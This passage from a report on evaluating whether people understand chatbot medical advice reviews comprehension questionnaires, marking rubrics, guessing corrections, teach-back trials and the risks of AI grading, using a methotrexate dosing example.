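*Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent*, a review of electronic consent, describes several other questionnaires. The Digitized Informed Consent Comprehension Questionnaire has 9 yes-or-no questions, 10 multiple-choice questions and 7 that people answer aloud from memory. The Brief Informed Consent Evaluation Protocol has 12 open questions, which the interviewer scores. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research scores understanding from 0 to 26, appreciation from 0 to 6 and reasoning from 0 to 8, and also covers whether the person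 can express a choice.

None of these questionnaires would work unchanged for a chatbot, because they ask about things like withdrawing from a trial. A company can copy the separate scores for knowledge, appreciation and confidence, but it has to write its own questions about methotrexate. Other researchers' validation of the QuIC does not make those new questions valid.

### What perceived understanding can support

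Two recent experiments measured understanding only by people's own ratings. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, studied explanations of two digital therapeutics (software programs that treat health conditions), one for insomnia and one for nicotine dependence. GPT-4o rewrote each manufacturer's explanation in simpler language, and three psychiatrists checked the result. Each experiment randomly assigned 500 adults from a Korean online panel to read the original or the rewrite. Participants answered five questions rating their understanding from 0 to 4, both before and after reading.

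| Experiment | Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | GPT-4o's rewrite | 1.29 | 1.61 | +0.32 |
| Insomnia | Original | 1.34 | 1.38 | +0.04 |
| Nicotine dependence | GPT-4o's rewrite | 1.30 | 1.55 | +0.25 |
| Nicotine dependence | Original | 1.32 | 1.35 | +0.03 |

The results are good evidence that people felt they understood more after reading the rewrites, because assignment was random, the groups were large, and both experiments had the same result. The manufacturers should worry that people who read the original felt hardly better informed than before. Even the people who read the rewrites ended up below 2, the middle of the scale.

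The experiments can't show whether anyone understood more, because nobody took a knowledge test, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't show that simpler wording caused the higher ratings, because the rewrites had bold type and clear paragraphs while the originals were plain text. The formatting alone could have made the rewrites feel easier.

Ratings are still worth collecting alongside a test. People who find a page confusing may stop reading it, and people who are confident in a dangerous plan are less likely to check it than people who doubt it. Researchers should also separate "I understood this" from "this text is easy to understand", as *An integrated conceptual framework for evaluating and improving 'understanding' in informed consent* does, because a person might think a text is clear for most people and still not understand it. But neither rating should count towards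 a pass mark. In the Tanzanian study, women rated about 34 of the 39 points as easy whichever test they had taken, including those who could mention only 24.

### Marking the answers

Open answers need a *rubric*, a written guide to classifying them. A simple example is HPTN (2006), a checklist from an HIV prevention trial of vaginal gels. It pairs open questions with the points a woman has to mention, such as that "not everyone receives a gel", and leaves room for comments. Ticking off points is quick, but it doesn't record whether someone said something dangerous.

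For the restatement question about methotrexate and folic acid, a rubric could have five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | "Methotrexate on Mondays, folic acid every day." |
| Partial | "Methotrexate is once a week." (Nothing about folic acid.) |
| Wrong | "I take both on Mondays." |
| Dangerous | "Methotrexate every morning, folic acid on Mondays." |
| Don't know | "I'm not sure. I'd have to check." |

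Taking folic acid only on Mondays leads to more side effects, while taking methotrexate every morning could be fatal, so the two errors belong in separate categories. The same categories work for the multiple-choice question, where options (a) and (c) are dangerous and (d) is wrong but not dangerous.

"Don't know" also needs to stay a separate category. Suppose 85% of users answer correctly after reading either of two versions of the reply. With version A, 12% don't know and 3% give a dangerous answer. With version B, those figures are swapped, so 120 in every 1,000 users plan an overdose, compared with 30 for version A. A company could set a maximum for dangerous answers alongside the pass mark.

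Offering "I don't know" reduces guessing, but some cautious people will choose it even when they know the answer. The interviewer can follow up with "If you had to take your tablets tomorrow, what would you do?" and record both answers. For a partial answer, a neutral prompt such as "And the folic acid?" is enough. The rubric should fix the wording of these prompts, or participants will score higher with a helpful interviewer than with a strict one.

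Two people should mark the answers independently, without knowing which version of the advice each person read. Their raw agreement can be misleading when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, both raters mark 4 as dangerous and 90 as not dangerous, and each flags 3 that the other did not. They agree on 94% of all the answers, but on only 4 of the 10 that either rater considered dangerous. Because each flagged 7 answers, chance alone would produce agreement on 0.07² + 0.93², or 87%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.94 − 0.87) ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54.

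In that case, the raters should go through the disagreements, rewrite the unclear parts of the rubric and mark a fresh set of answers. A pharmacist can settle any remaining disagreements. A language model could do some of the marking, but only after someone has checked its marks against those of human raters.

### Guessing, and getting everything right

People can get a closed question right by luck. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* gives the expected scores for someone who knows nothing, such as 20% with five options and 25% with four. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses evenly, researchers can estimate how many people did know it:

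> share who knew = (share correct − 1/options) ÷ (1 − 1/options)

If 70 out of 100 people answer a four-option question correctly, the estimated share who knew the answer is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. This assumes that the other 40 people guessed at random and 10 of them guessed correctly.

Applying this to the Tanzanian study lowers the 83% on true-or-false statements to 66%, close to the 61% for open questions.

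But people rarely guess evenly. If two of the four options are obviously silly, people who don't know the answer guess between the other two, and a score of 70% implies that only 40% knew. If 20 of the 100 people confidently choose the wrong plan, like Imran, they aren't guessing, and about 67% knew. The correction gives a rough estimate of how many people in a group knew the answer, but it can't show whether a particular person knew or guessed. It can also help when setting a pass mark. If people guess evenly, a score of 90% means that about 87% knew the answer to a four-option question, but only 80% knew the answer to a true-or-false question.

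Select-all questions are harder to get right by luck. With five boxes there are 32 ways to tick them, so someone choosing at random has about a 3% chance of getting them all right. But marking the whole question as right or wrong is too strict for the warning signs, because it gives the same score to someone who would make an unnecessary call to the doctor about aching joints and someone who leaves out fever and could die. It's better to report the share who ticked each warning sign, along with the share who ticked every box and may not have been reading.

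Users also have to get several points right at once. If 85% understand each of three points and mistakes on different points are independent, 0.85³, or about 61%, understand all three. If the same people make all the mistakes, 85% understand all three. If nobody makes more than one mistake, 55% do. If each person answers all three questions, researchers can count how many got all three right instead of assuming how the mistakes overlap.

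### Questions written by language models

Writing good questions for hundreds of topics takes clinicians a long time, so companies will want language models to do it. *AI meets informed consent* (Waters, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms of cancer trials. Its answers agreed closely with those of human annotators recruited online. That suggests the questions had clear answers, but a question can have a clear answer and still be poor, like the one about methotrexate. In more than 80% of surveys in the same study, respondents said a summary had improved their understanding of one trial, but this was their own opinion, not a score on the questions.

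Choosing which questions to ask is a harder problem. In *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote ten select-all questions about each of 119 health research reviews, and annotators with medical training chose four of the ten. Three annotators first chose questions for the same ten reviews. Their choices overlapped by 41%, measured as the questions both people chose as a share of all the questions either chose. Two people choosing four out of ten at random would average about 27%. The annotators discussed their differences and then each handled about a third of the remaining reviews alone, so which questions a reader got depended partly on who had picked them.

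Some disagreement between reviewers is harmless, since several questions can be equally good. But on a test of the methotrexate reply, one reviewer might keep the question about mixing up the medicines and another might drop it. A list of critical points largely prevents this, because the model has to write a question for each point and clinicians check whether the question tests it.

The list also helps make comparisons between two versions of a text fair. If the model writes its questions from one version, people who read that version have an advantage. Guidroz and colleagues avoided this by writing their questions before seeing the simplified texts. They used a model for ideas in a small portion of cases, and at least two researchers reviewed every question.

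Another useful check is to give the questions to people who haven't read the text. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) compared how often people answered correctly with and without the text, which measures how much a question depends on reading it. Human-written questions were the hardest to guess without the text, and GPT-4's were the easiest to answer with it. Questions by Llama 2, a weaker model, depended least on reading. The human results came from only ten texts, and both models are now old, but researchers can use the same check on questions from any model.

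A question is almost useless for judging a reply if nearly as many people answer it correctly without reading the reply as after reading it. Suppose 88% of people who haven't read the methotrexate reply know that taking too much of a medicine can be dangerous, compared with 91% of those who have. A question about the schedule would be more useful if 30% answered correctly without the reply and 85% with it. Someone who already knew that methotrexate is weekly is just as safe as someone who learned it from the reply, but the company can't credit the chatbot with that knowledge.

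Clinicians can do all these checks on questions for a fixed list of common topics, but not on new questions that a model writes for each conversation, such as one about a particular antibiotic. Unchecked questions can still help find conversations that a clinician should look at, but answers to them shouldn't count towards a pass mark.

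## Teach-back as a teaching method and as a measurement

A researcher who finds out that Imran is about to take methotrexate every morning has to correct him. Clinicians can build such corrections into their explanations. In *teach-back*, a clinician explains something, asks the patient to explain it back in their own words, clears up any mistakes and checks again. Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), in *Teach-back*, describe repeating these steps until the patient can recall the information correctly.

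A clinician who uses teach-back teaches the patient and also learns what the patient had understood. Researchers can use the patient's answers as a measurement only if they separate the answers given before the clinician's corrections from those given after.

### The procedure

Suppose Imran has read the chatbot's reply and talks to a pharmacist before he takes his first tablet. They might go through the schedule like this:

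1. The pharmacist explains one thing in plain words. Methotrexate is once a week, on Mondays, and folic acid is every day. She leaves the warning signs for later.
2. She asks Imran to restate it and takes the blame for any confusion: "That's two medicines with two different schedules, and I may not have been clear. How are you going to take them?"
3. She compares his answer with the critical points. Imran plans to take "methotrexate every morning and folic acid on Mondays", so he has remembered both frequencies and swapped the medicines.
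4. She explains it again in a different way, because the first way didn't work. She gets out a pill box, puts three methotrexate tablets in the Monday compartment, points out that both words begin with M, and puts one folic acid tablet in every compartment.
5. She checks again, with a question he can't answer by repeating her words: "What will you take on Tuesday morning?" Imran says he will take just the folic acid.

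If he had said methotrexate, she would have gone back to step 4 and tried something else. She then does a separate teach-back for the warning about fever.

When the advice involves a physical skill, patients can demonstrate it instead of describing it. Talevski and colleagues include a study in which 42 people with asthma or chronic lung disease learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round all of them did.

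Imran's answer to the pharmacist's first question reflects both what he understood from her and what he had already learned from the chatbot. To find out what he learned from the chatbot alone, she would have to ask him how he plans to take the tablets before explaining anything.

### Where it came from and how often clinicians do it

Consent researchers have used repeated testing for decades. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (2013), a review of 54 ways to improve consent to research, includes a 1983 trial of it with elderly volunteers. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006), researchers used a method they called *teach-to-goal* as part of the consent process. They read a consent form to 204 people aged 50 or over, asked seven comprehension questions, explained again what people had got wrong, and repeated this until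 the participants understood everything.

In ordinary care, doctors seldom check what patients have understood. For *Closing the loop* (2003), researchers recorded visits between 38 doctors at a public hospital in San Francisco and 74 patients who had diabetes and trouble understanding health information. Doctors introduced new concepts in 61 of the visits, and in 12 of those 61 (20%) they checked whether the patient had understood or could recall any of them. They checked 15 of the 124 new concepts (12%).

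Patients whose doctors checked their understanding were more likely to have good control of their blood sugar. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was about 15, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 111. That interval is too wide to give a useful estimate of the size of any benefit. The checking itself may have had no effect, since doctors who check may also be better doctors in other ways.

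Organisations such as the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association now recommend teach-back, but doctors may overestimate how often they use it. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* describes a 2019 study in which doctors in training thought they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After a training programme, they used it 53% of the time. Doctors who overrate their patients' understanding have little reason to check it. In a study that Talevski and colleagues cite, 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could state it correctly.

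### What the trials found

Talevski and colleagues reviewed 20 studies and counted teach-back as effective in 19 of them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because they rated seven of the studies as weak and the outcomes ranged from inhaler technique to happiness. The count also seems generous. In one of the studies, of 171 people with diabetes, those who had teach-back recalled more right afterwards but knew no more two weeks later. In another, an Australian trial of a telephone health service, the two main differences both had a p-value of 0.06, above the usual threshold. At least one of these two studies must be among the 19 counted as effective.

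The evidence is strongest for giving medicines correctly. Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı (2026), in *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare*, reviewed nine randomised trials with 1,299 participants. Two of the trials watched how accurately parents measured liquid medicine for their children:

| Trial | What counted as an error | With teach-back | Standard counselling |
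|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, medicines given daily | A dose more than 20% off | 5.4% | 47.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, medicines given as needed | A dose more than 20% off | 15.6% | 40.0% |
| Carroll and colleagues, new prescriptions after a hospital stay | Any dosing error | 30.4% | 54.2% |

Şenol and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate on GRADE, a standard scale that runs from very low to high. The outcome also suits methotrexate, because the researchers checked what parents did with the medicine rather than what they said about it.

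The certainty of the evidence on knowledge was low. In the trial by Carroll and colleagues, 78.9% of parents who had teach-back could name at least two side effects, compared with 18.8% of parents who did not have it. The teach-back group was also more likely to know the dose and how long to give the medicine. But the groups did not differ significantly in whether they knew how often to give it, the critical point that Imran got wrong.

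Missing answers are a problem too. In a third trial, by Li and colleagues, 71% of the parents who answered in the teach-back group knew a safe dose of a common painkiller two to three days after leaving an emergency department, compared with 45% in the other group. But the researchers had answers from only 35 of the 66 parents in the teach-back group and 62 of the 83 in the other. If every parent they missed had been wrong, the figures would be 38% and 34%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much of the difference could depend on who responded.

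A 2026 meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues, cited by Şenol and colleagues, found that teach-back had no consistent effect on what adult patients and their caregivers knew. It did find improvements in people's confidence that they could manage their health and in whether they followed advice. The certainty of the evidence was low to very low, and results varied a lot between trials.

The meta-analysis by Vick and colleagues found that teach-back does not reliably increase people's knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reviewed 18 studies and found that knowledge, understanding and self-care were the outcomes that improved most consistently. The meta-analysis is the better guide to whether teach-back causes people to know more, because it included only randomised trials, while only five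 of the 18 studies in the review were randomised. Rosa and colleagues also set out to map the research, so they summarised the direction of the results without estimating the size of the effects.

It is odd that people would follow advice better without knowing more. Perhaps the knowledge tests were poor, or patients who had received more attention exaggerated more about how well they followed the advice. Teach-back may also help people in ways that a knowledge test misses, for example by getting them to plan how they will take a medicine.

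Teach-back can also make people feel that they understand more without any sign that they do. *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management* (Lindblom, Ytterberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 stroke patients in Stockholm who had teach-back and a structured letter at discharge with 21 who had the usual discharge. A week later, the teach-back group gave higher ratings to their understanding of what their medicines were for and how to take them. But the groups did not differ when the researchers asked which medicines were new or had changed, and why, and checked the answers against the medical records. The groups also did not differ in how well they said they took their medicines.

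With 38 patients, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in knowledge. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the groups, and 10 of the 17 in the teach-back group had been to university, compared with 6 of the 21 others. But if Lindblom and colleagues had collected only the ratings, teach-back would have looked like a success.

Hospital readmissions depend less directly on comprehension, and the results are less consistent. White and colleagues followed 276 patients with heart failure and tested their recall in hospital and again about a week after they went home. According to Rosa and colleagues, patients retained more knowledge, but readmissions within 30 days did not fall significantly. A rural hospital programme that included teach-back reported 37% fewer readmissions, but it introduced a whole care plan at the same time. Readmissions are a poor test of whether teach-back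 improves understanding, because someone with heart failure can understand every instruction and still be readmitted when their heart gets worse.

### How much of the benefit comes from teach-back

The trials of children's medicines tested teach-back as part of a package. Yin and colleagues combined it with plain language, picture instructions, a demonstration and a standard dosing tool, and Carroll and colleagues used a similar combination. A parent with a clearly marked syringe might measure the right dose without explaining it back. In an asthma trial with 398 children, the families who had teach-back had much lower odds of a hospital stay, but they also got home visits and supportive phone calls.

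Şenol and colleagues describe a trial in which Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of teach-back. Chen and colleagues showed 85 parents and other caregivers pictures of how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a child's brush, and used teach-back with 43 of them. Those 43 came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The right amount is easy to show in a picture, so there may have been little left for teach-back to improve.

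Two other comparisons point the same way. In an Iranian trial of children with type 1 diabetes, teach-back did much better than routine education but about the same as multimedia education. Blood sugar improved so much in both the teach-back and multimedia groups that Şenol and colleagues doubt the results are plausible. In a trial of 99 patients about to have injections into the spine or nearby joints, one group had to repeat 12 key points to the doctor without a mistake before they could consent. They then scored 7.4 out of 10 on a questionnaire, compared with 5.5 after the standard consent process. A third group, who looked at diagrams of the same 12 points instead, scored 7.3.

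Going over the information a second time may therefore explain much of the benefit, whether or not the patient explains anything back. Time could matter as well. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* reports that, among the patients with heart failure taught by White and colleagues, those taught for longer retained significantly more. A trial that compares teach-back with a shorter conversation can't separate the effect of explaining back from the effects of repetition and time. The control group would need an equally long conversation in which the clinician repeats the key points but never asks the patient to restate them.

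Reviews of consent research have found mixed results for teach-back. Among approaches tested between 2008 and 2018 for consent to surgery and other procedures, all three that used teach-back or a quiz with feedback improved comprehension, compared with 6 of 14 written approaches and 15 of 27 that used media such as videos and posters. In the largest of the three trials, with 575 patients, the intervention raised the average score from 68.2% to 71.4%. The gain was statistically significant but small, given that it required a conversation with every patient.

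*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* found that only one of three approaches with quizzes and feedback significantly improved understanding, compared with three of six that used longer discussions. The review also pooled four trials of longer discussions, but it reports the improvement as 0.53 standard deviations in the abstract and 1.03 in the main text. Either would be a worthwhile gain, but because the figures differ so much, neither is safe to quote as the effect of longer discussions.

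The pharmacist still has good reason to use teach-back. If she had only given Imran a diagram, he might have understood it, but she would not have known whether he did. Even if teach-back teaches no better than a good picture, it can reveal that a patient is about to take an overdose while there is still time to prevent it.

### Sixty per cent or ninety-five

Suppose the pharmacist uses teach-back with 100 people who have read the chatbot's reply. She first asks each person how they plan to take the two medicines, then re-explains the schedule up to twice to anyone who gets it wrong.

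| When she asks | People she asks | Right this time | Right so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the chatbot's reply | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| After one re-explanation | 40 | 25 | 85 |
| After two re-explanations | 15 | 10 | 95 |

The *first-pass rate* is the share of people who restate a point correctly before any re-explanation. Here it is 60%, and it measures how well people understood the chatbot's reply alone. The 95% includes the effect of the pharmacist, her pill box and two more attempts, so a company that reported "95% of our users understood the schedule" on this evidence would be taking credit for her work. If 10,000 people read the reply and nobody checks on them, the company should expect about 4,000 of them to have the schedule wrong, rather than the 500 implied by the 95% figure.

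Almost any explanation will reach a high final rate if people get enough attempts. If each explanation had a 60% chance of working, regardless of what came before, about 94% of people (1 − 0.4³) would understand within three attempts. The final rate can also be the same for explanations that differ in clarity. If 85 people understood a clearer version of the reply straight away, 8 more after one re-explanation and 2 more after a second, the final rate would still be 95%. But the pharmacist would have to re-explain the schedule only 22 times instead of 55, and without a pharmacist, 15 people would be wrong instead of 40.

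Which figure matters more depends on how the service works. If users get only the reply, the pass mark should apply to the first-pass rate. If every user completes the teach-back loop before taking a tablet, the final rate is closer to what they understand by then, and the first-pass rate shows how many needed further explanation. The company should publish both rates, along with the number of people who never explained the advice correctly.

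The difference between first-pass and eventual understanding can be large. In *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients*, only 28% of people answered all seven questions correctly on the first pass, although the form was at a sixth-grade reading level and someone had read it aloud to them. Getting all seven right is a strict standard: if mistakes on different questions were unrelated, 28% would correspond to about 83% correct on each question. A clinic that recorded only whether people eventually understood everything would have neither number.

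The final rate can also leave out people who never passed. The protocol for *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans*, a trial about planning for future medical care, sensibly excludes people who can't pass the comprehension check after three attempts, so everyone who enters the trial has passed. If the pharmacist applied the same rule, she would exclude the last 5 of her 100 people and could truthfully report that 100% of the remaining 95 understood.

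Even the improvement from 60 to 95 is only partly due to her explanations. Some of the 40 people who were wrong at first may have misspoken or skimmed the reply, and would have corrected themselves if she had simply asked again. If 10 of them would have done so, the first re-explanation helped 15 people rather than 25. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* describes a related problem with trials of quizzes. Often only the people who fail the first quiz take a second one, so comparing the two scores is not a randomised experiment. To measure what the loop adds, researchers have to randomly assign people to have it or not, then give everyone the same separate test.

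That test should use new questions. After the loop, Imran has practised the answer to "What will you take on Tuesday morning?", so he might get it right without knowing what to do about a dose he forgot on Monday.

The first-pass rate has weaknesses too. Clinicians who know they are about to check a patient's understanding may explain things better than usual. Darren DeWalt, who co-wrote a US government toolkit that includes teach-back, told American Medical News (2012) that "it changes how we communicate the information that first time around". This is good for patients, but it means that the first-pass rate can be higher in a clinic that uses teach-back than in one that doesn't. A stored chatbot reply stays the same whether or not anyone checks understanding, but people may read it more carefully if they know a question is coming, so researchers should let them finish reading before mentioning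 one.

Using teach-back as a measurement takes a little more discipline than using it to teach. The pharmacist has to ask everyone the same first question and write down the answer word for word before she reacts, because even a nod or a raised eyebrow can make someone change their answer. She also has to record each critical point separately, and should count how many times she re-explained it. If the written answers show that 35 of the 40 people who were wrong had swapped the two medicines, the company knows which sentence to rewrite.

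### Parroting, politeness and forgetting

Patients can repeat an explanation without understanding it. If the pharmacist says "methotrexate on Mondays, folic acid every day" and Imran says it back two seconds later, this shows only that he heard the instructions. The patients who repeated all 12 points about their injections without a mistake still lost about a quarter of the marks on the questionnaire. Some of the questions may have covered other things, but perfect repetition didn't guarantee a good score. Asking patients what they will do on a particular day, or talking about something else for a few minutes first, makes it harder for them to answer by repetition alone.

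A more common failure is to ask a question that the patient can answer with "yes". In *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients*, a doctor recalls telling a man who took glipizide for diabetes to add a second drug, metformin. Three months later, the man's blood sugar was still high. The doctor asked whether he had any problems with the metformin, and he said no, it wasn't bad. The doctor then asked whether he was taking both drugs, and learned that he had stopped the glipizide because he thought the metformin was meant to replace it. His "no" was honest, like Imran's "yes, that was clear". In *Does that make sense?*, a talk at a medical ethics conference, Coleman (2026) argues that relying on patients' own reports of understanding undermines the quality and safety of care.

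Clinicians often fall back on yes-or-no questions because teach-back feels awkward. In *Learning Teach-Back in clinical practice* (Mälstam, Ytterberg and colleagues, 2026), a researcher watched 11 conversations between patients and hospital staff trained in the method. In one, the clinician hesitated, looked at their notes and asked whether the patient had any questions, instead of asking the patient to summarise. Neither seemed sure whether the conversation was over. Some staff found the method so unnatural that they stopped using it.

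Doctors may be worrying too much about offending patients with teach-back. One of the experts who recommended it admitted that it can sound condescending, as in "Tell me what I just told you." But in a study described by the American Academy of Family Physicians, 100 patients watched a video of a doctor using teach-back and another of a doctor asking "Do you understand?", and they strongly preferred the teach-back video. This is only modest evidence about how patients feel during teach-back, because watching a video is less embarrassing than getting the answer wrong yourself.

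Embarrassment also affects the measurement, because shy people may say less than they know. When the pharmacist says she may not have explained it well, she is being polite and trying to get a more accurate answer.

A patient who passes a teach-back on Monday may have forgotten the advice by the end of the month. In the diabetes study that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, the advantage of teach-back had disappeared after two weeks. The effects of more teaching seem to last longer. In a Finnish trial of 100 patients waiting for spinal surgery, half took a knowledge test, got it back with corrections and then discussed it with a nurse by phone. Six months later, they scored an average of 20.3 out of 27, compared with 14.6 for the patients who had only the usual education. One successful teach-back about fever therefore doesn't show that Doreen will remember the advice in February. The pharmacist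 could ask her about it again each time she collects her tablets, without first reminding her of the answer.

Clinicians in a trial of teach-back may rarely use it. Rosa and colleagues found that the main weaknesses of the heart studies included poor reporting of staff training and of whether staff had followed the method. This makes disappointing results hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of patients understand their medicines without teach-back and 95% would with it. If clinicians use it with 53% of their patients, as the young doctors did after training, the share who understand rises to about 79%. If they use it with 2.5%, as the doctors did before training, the share rises only to about 61%, and researchers would probably conclude that the method doesn't work.

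To measure how often clinicians use teach-back, someone has to listen to a sample of the conversations and count how often the clinician asked an open question, the patient answered it in their own words, and the clinician checked again after correcting a mistake. Asking the clinicians won't help, since those doctors had put their own figure at 60%. The repeat check is the easiest step to leave out. A pharmacist who corrects Imran, hears him say "Oh, right" and moves on has not found out whether he now understands the schedule.

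## Using AI to question users or to simulate them

A pharmacist can't talk to all 10,000 people who read the methotrexate reply in a year, but a chatbot could run teach-back with each of them. A company could instead put its comprehension questions to *simulated readers*, language models told to answer as a certain kind of patient would. Teach-back by a chatbot produces evidence about the people who will take the tablets. Simulated readers are much cheaper, but their answers are evidence about patients only if the models make the same mistakes as patients.

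### How a chatbot would run teach-back

Chatbots rarely check understanding unless someone designs them to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined what several chatbots wrote about common cancer operations. Only one reply, from ChatGPT, included any attempt to check what the reader had understood.

*AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* (Thakkar, Bhattu and Desai, 2026) proposes a system for dental clinics that would fit its explanation to the patient's reading level and the risk of the procedure, record the patient's restatement, score its meaning, and explain again whatever the patient got wrong. The paper does not report a trial of the system. Its evidence comes mostly from outside dentistry, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

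The chatbot would begin by asking Imran how he will take his two medicines. If the question contains the answer ("So that's methotrexate on Mondays, right?"), he only has to agree. If the chatbot's advice is still on the screen, he can copy it, so it's better to ask what he will take on Tuesday morning. He can also ignore the question, which is much easier with a chatbot than with a pharmacist. The company should count people who don't answer as unchecked instead of dropping them from the total.

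If Imran speaks instead of typing, software has to transcribe what he says. Thakkar and colleagues cite word error rates of 10% to 15% for clinical conversations and argue that small errors usually leave the meaning intact. At a 10% error rate, assuming independent errors, the software has about a 52% chance of getting at least one word wrong in the seven-word answer "Methotrexate on Mondays, folic acid every day." Writing "Monday" for "Mondays" does no harm, but an error in a drug name could turn a right answer into a wrong one. Speech recognition also works worse for some accents and dialects, so a low score may reflect how someone talks. Showing people the text and letting them correct it would catch many of these errors.

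A model that accepts audio may not need a transcript. In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues recorded 30 volunteers reciting health information and compared ChatGPT's marks with those of three senior nurses. Agreement with the nurses (weighted kappa) was 0.72 when ChatGPT marked automatic transcripts and 0.87 when it marked the recordings. But the transcript method looked for matching words while the audio method compared meanings, so either the audio or the change in marking method could explain the improvement.

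Sun and colleagues then used the audio method in a trial with 180 hospital patients, where ChatGPT counted the key points that each patient recited correctly. Patients who heard the material in a clone of their own voice averaged 92.5%, compared with 73.2% after ordinary teaching. The score measures how well patients repeat the material, so Celia could do very well on it by reciting every warning sign.

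The next step is to compare the restatement with the critical points. Imran's "methotrexate every morning and folic acid on Mondays" contains nearly every word a correct answer needs, so a keyword grader will pass it. A language model can do better if its rubric lists swapping the two drugs as a dangerous answer. The model also has to recognise correct answers that nobody anticipated, such as "the yellow ones on bin day".

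We should not assume that a model can do this kind of marking unchecked. In *Enhancing Automated Health Literacy Feedback*, Chen, Tran and colleagues had small language models judge whether nurses had used teach-back, plain language and open questions in nine scripts. The best model agreed with experts 63% of the time, up from 26% for an earlier version. The sample was very small and the models graded clinicians rather than patients, but judging whether Imran understood seems at least as hard as judging whether a nurse used teach-back.

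If Imran fails, the chatbot explains the schedule again and asks a new question. It can produce a new explanation in seconds, but no clinician has reviewed it, and it might contain a mistake or just repeat the old wording. Failing someone who was right also does harm. Doreen has the schedule right, and a chatbot that tells her to think again could talk her out of it.

Some people will still be wrong after two attempts, and the chatbot then has to hand them over to a person. Thakkar and colleagues want a limit on the number of rounds and a clinician who can overrule the score. For methotrexate, it would be safer to alert a pharmacist as soon as someone gives a dangerous answer, because Imran may close the chat before the second explanation. Telling Imran to check with his pharmacist doesn't count as handing him over, because he sees no reason to check.

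The proposal also includes a stored record of each patient's "verified understanding", partly to reduce the clinic's legal risk. Such a record is useful if it contains the patient's actual words, but a pass alone shows only how the software rated the patient's understanding, and clinics could come to rely on it as they have relied on signatures.

### Two small tests with people

Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built NoteAid-Chatbot, which teaches people about a hospital discharge note through conversation. They tested it with 13 students who played patients. Each student chatted by text with an educator for 15 minutes, without seeing the note, and then took a comprehension test that experts had written.

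| Educator | Students | Average health literacy score | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 | 33.20 | 0.650 |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 34.25 | 0.719 |
| Expert | 4 | 35.75 | 0.750 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot surpasses non-expert humans, but their results can't support that. The groups were too small for a significance test, as the researchers acknowledge, and the tests had only 5 to 10 questions. If one of the four students taught by the chatbot had got two or three more questions wrong, the chatbot's lead over the non-experts would have disappeared. The groups' test scores also follow the same order as their health literacy, which was measured before any teaching.

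*“Digital Clinicians” Performing Obesity Medication Self-Injection Education* is better evidence because it tested real patients. An AI avatar taught 27 people who were starting weekly semaglutide injections, and nurses taught another 16. The median score on a knowledge test afterwards was 10 with the avatar and 8 with the nurses, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The avatar gave a tutorial that clinicians had checked, so the result is weak evidence about explanations that a chatbot generates during a conversation.

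Neither study isolated the effect of asking people to restate the advice. Doing so would require comparing two chatbots that give the same explanation, only one of which uses teach-back. The trials of teach-back by clinicians didn't isolate this effect either, so it isn't safe to apply their results to chatbots.

### When the explainer also marks the answers

Imran's pharmacist explains the schedule and then judges whether he has understood it, so she too is assessing her own explanation. But a lenient chatbot misjudges more people than a lenient pharmacist does, because it assesses everyone who uses it and she assesses only her own patients.

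If the same model explains medical advice and grades people's understanding of it, one error can affect both the explanation and the grade. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone to take methotrexate daily will probably also mark the answer "every day" as correct. It may also pass people who repeat its phrases, whether or not they understand them.

The company also has a conflict of interest. If its engineers adjust the chatbot each month to raise the share of users who pass, they could make its explanations clearer, but it would be less work to make the questions easier, the hints heavier or the grading more generous. Nobody could tell from the pass rate alone which they had done.

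Clinicians should write the critical points and the rubric before anyone sees the results. A different model can grade the answers, given only the question, the restatement and the rubric. But the two models may share blind spots, which limits the benefit, so people still have to mark a sample of the answers.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose 1,000 users restate the methotrexate schedule, and 600 of them understand it and restate it correctly. The grader passes 95% of correct restatements and 20% of wrong ones.

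| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement is correct | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Restatement is wrong | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

The company would report that 65% of users understood, when the true figure is 60%. The two figures are close only because the 30 people wrongly failed partly offset the 80 wrongly passed. A medical chatbot has just told those 80 people that their mistaken plan is right, which may be worse than no check at all.

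The size and direction of the error depend on how many people understand. The same grader that passes 65% of people when 60% understand would pass only 87.5% when 90% do. If a rewrite raised true understanding from 60% to 90%, the company would therefore measure a gain of 22.5 percentage points instead of 30.

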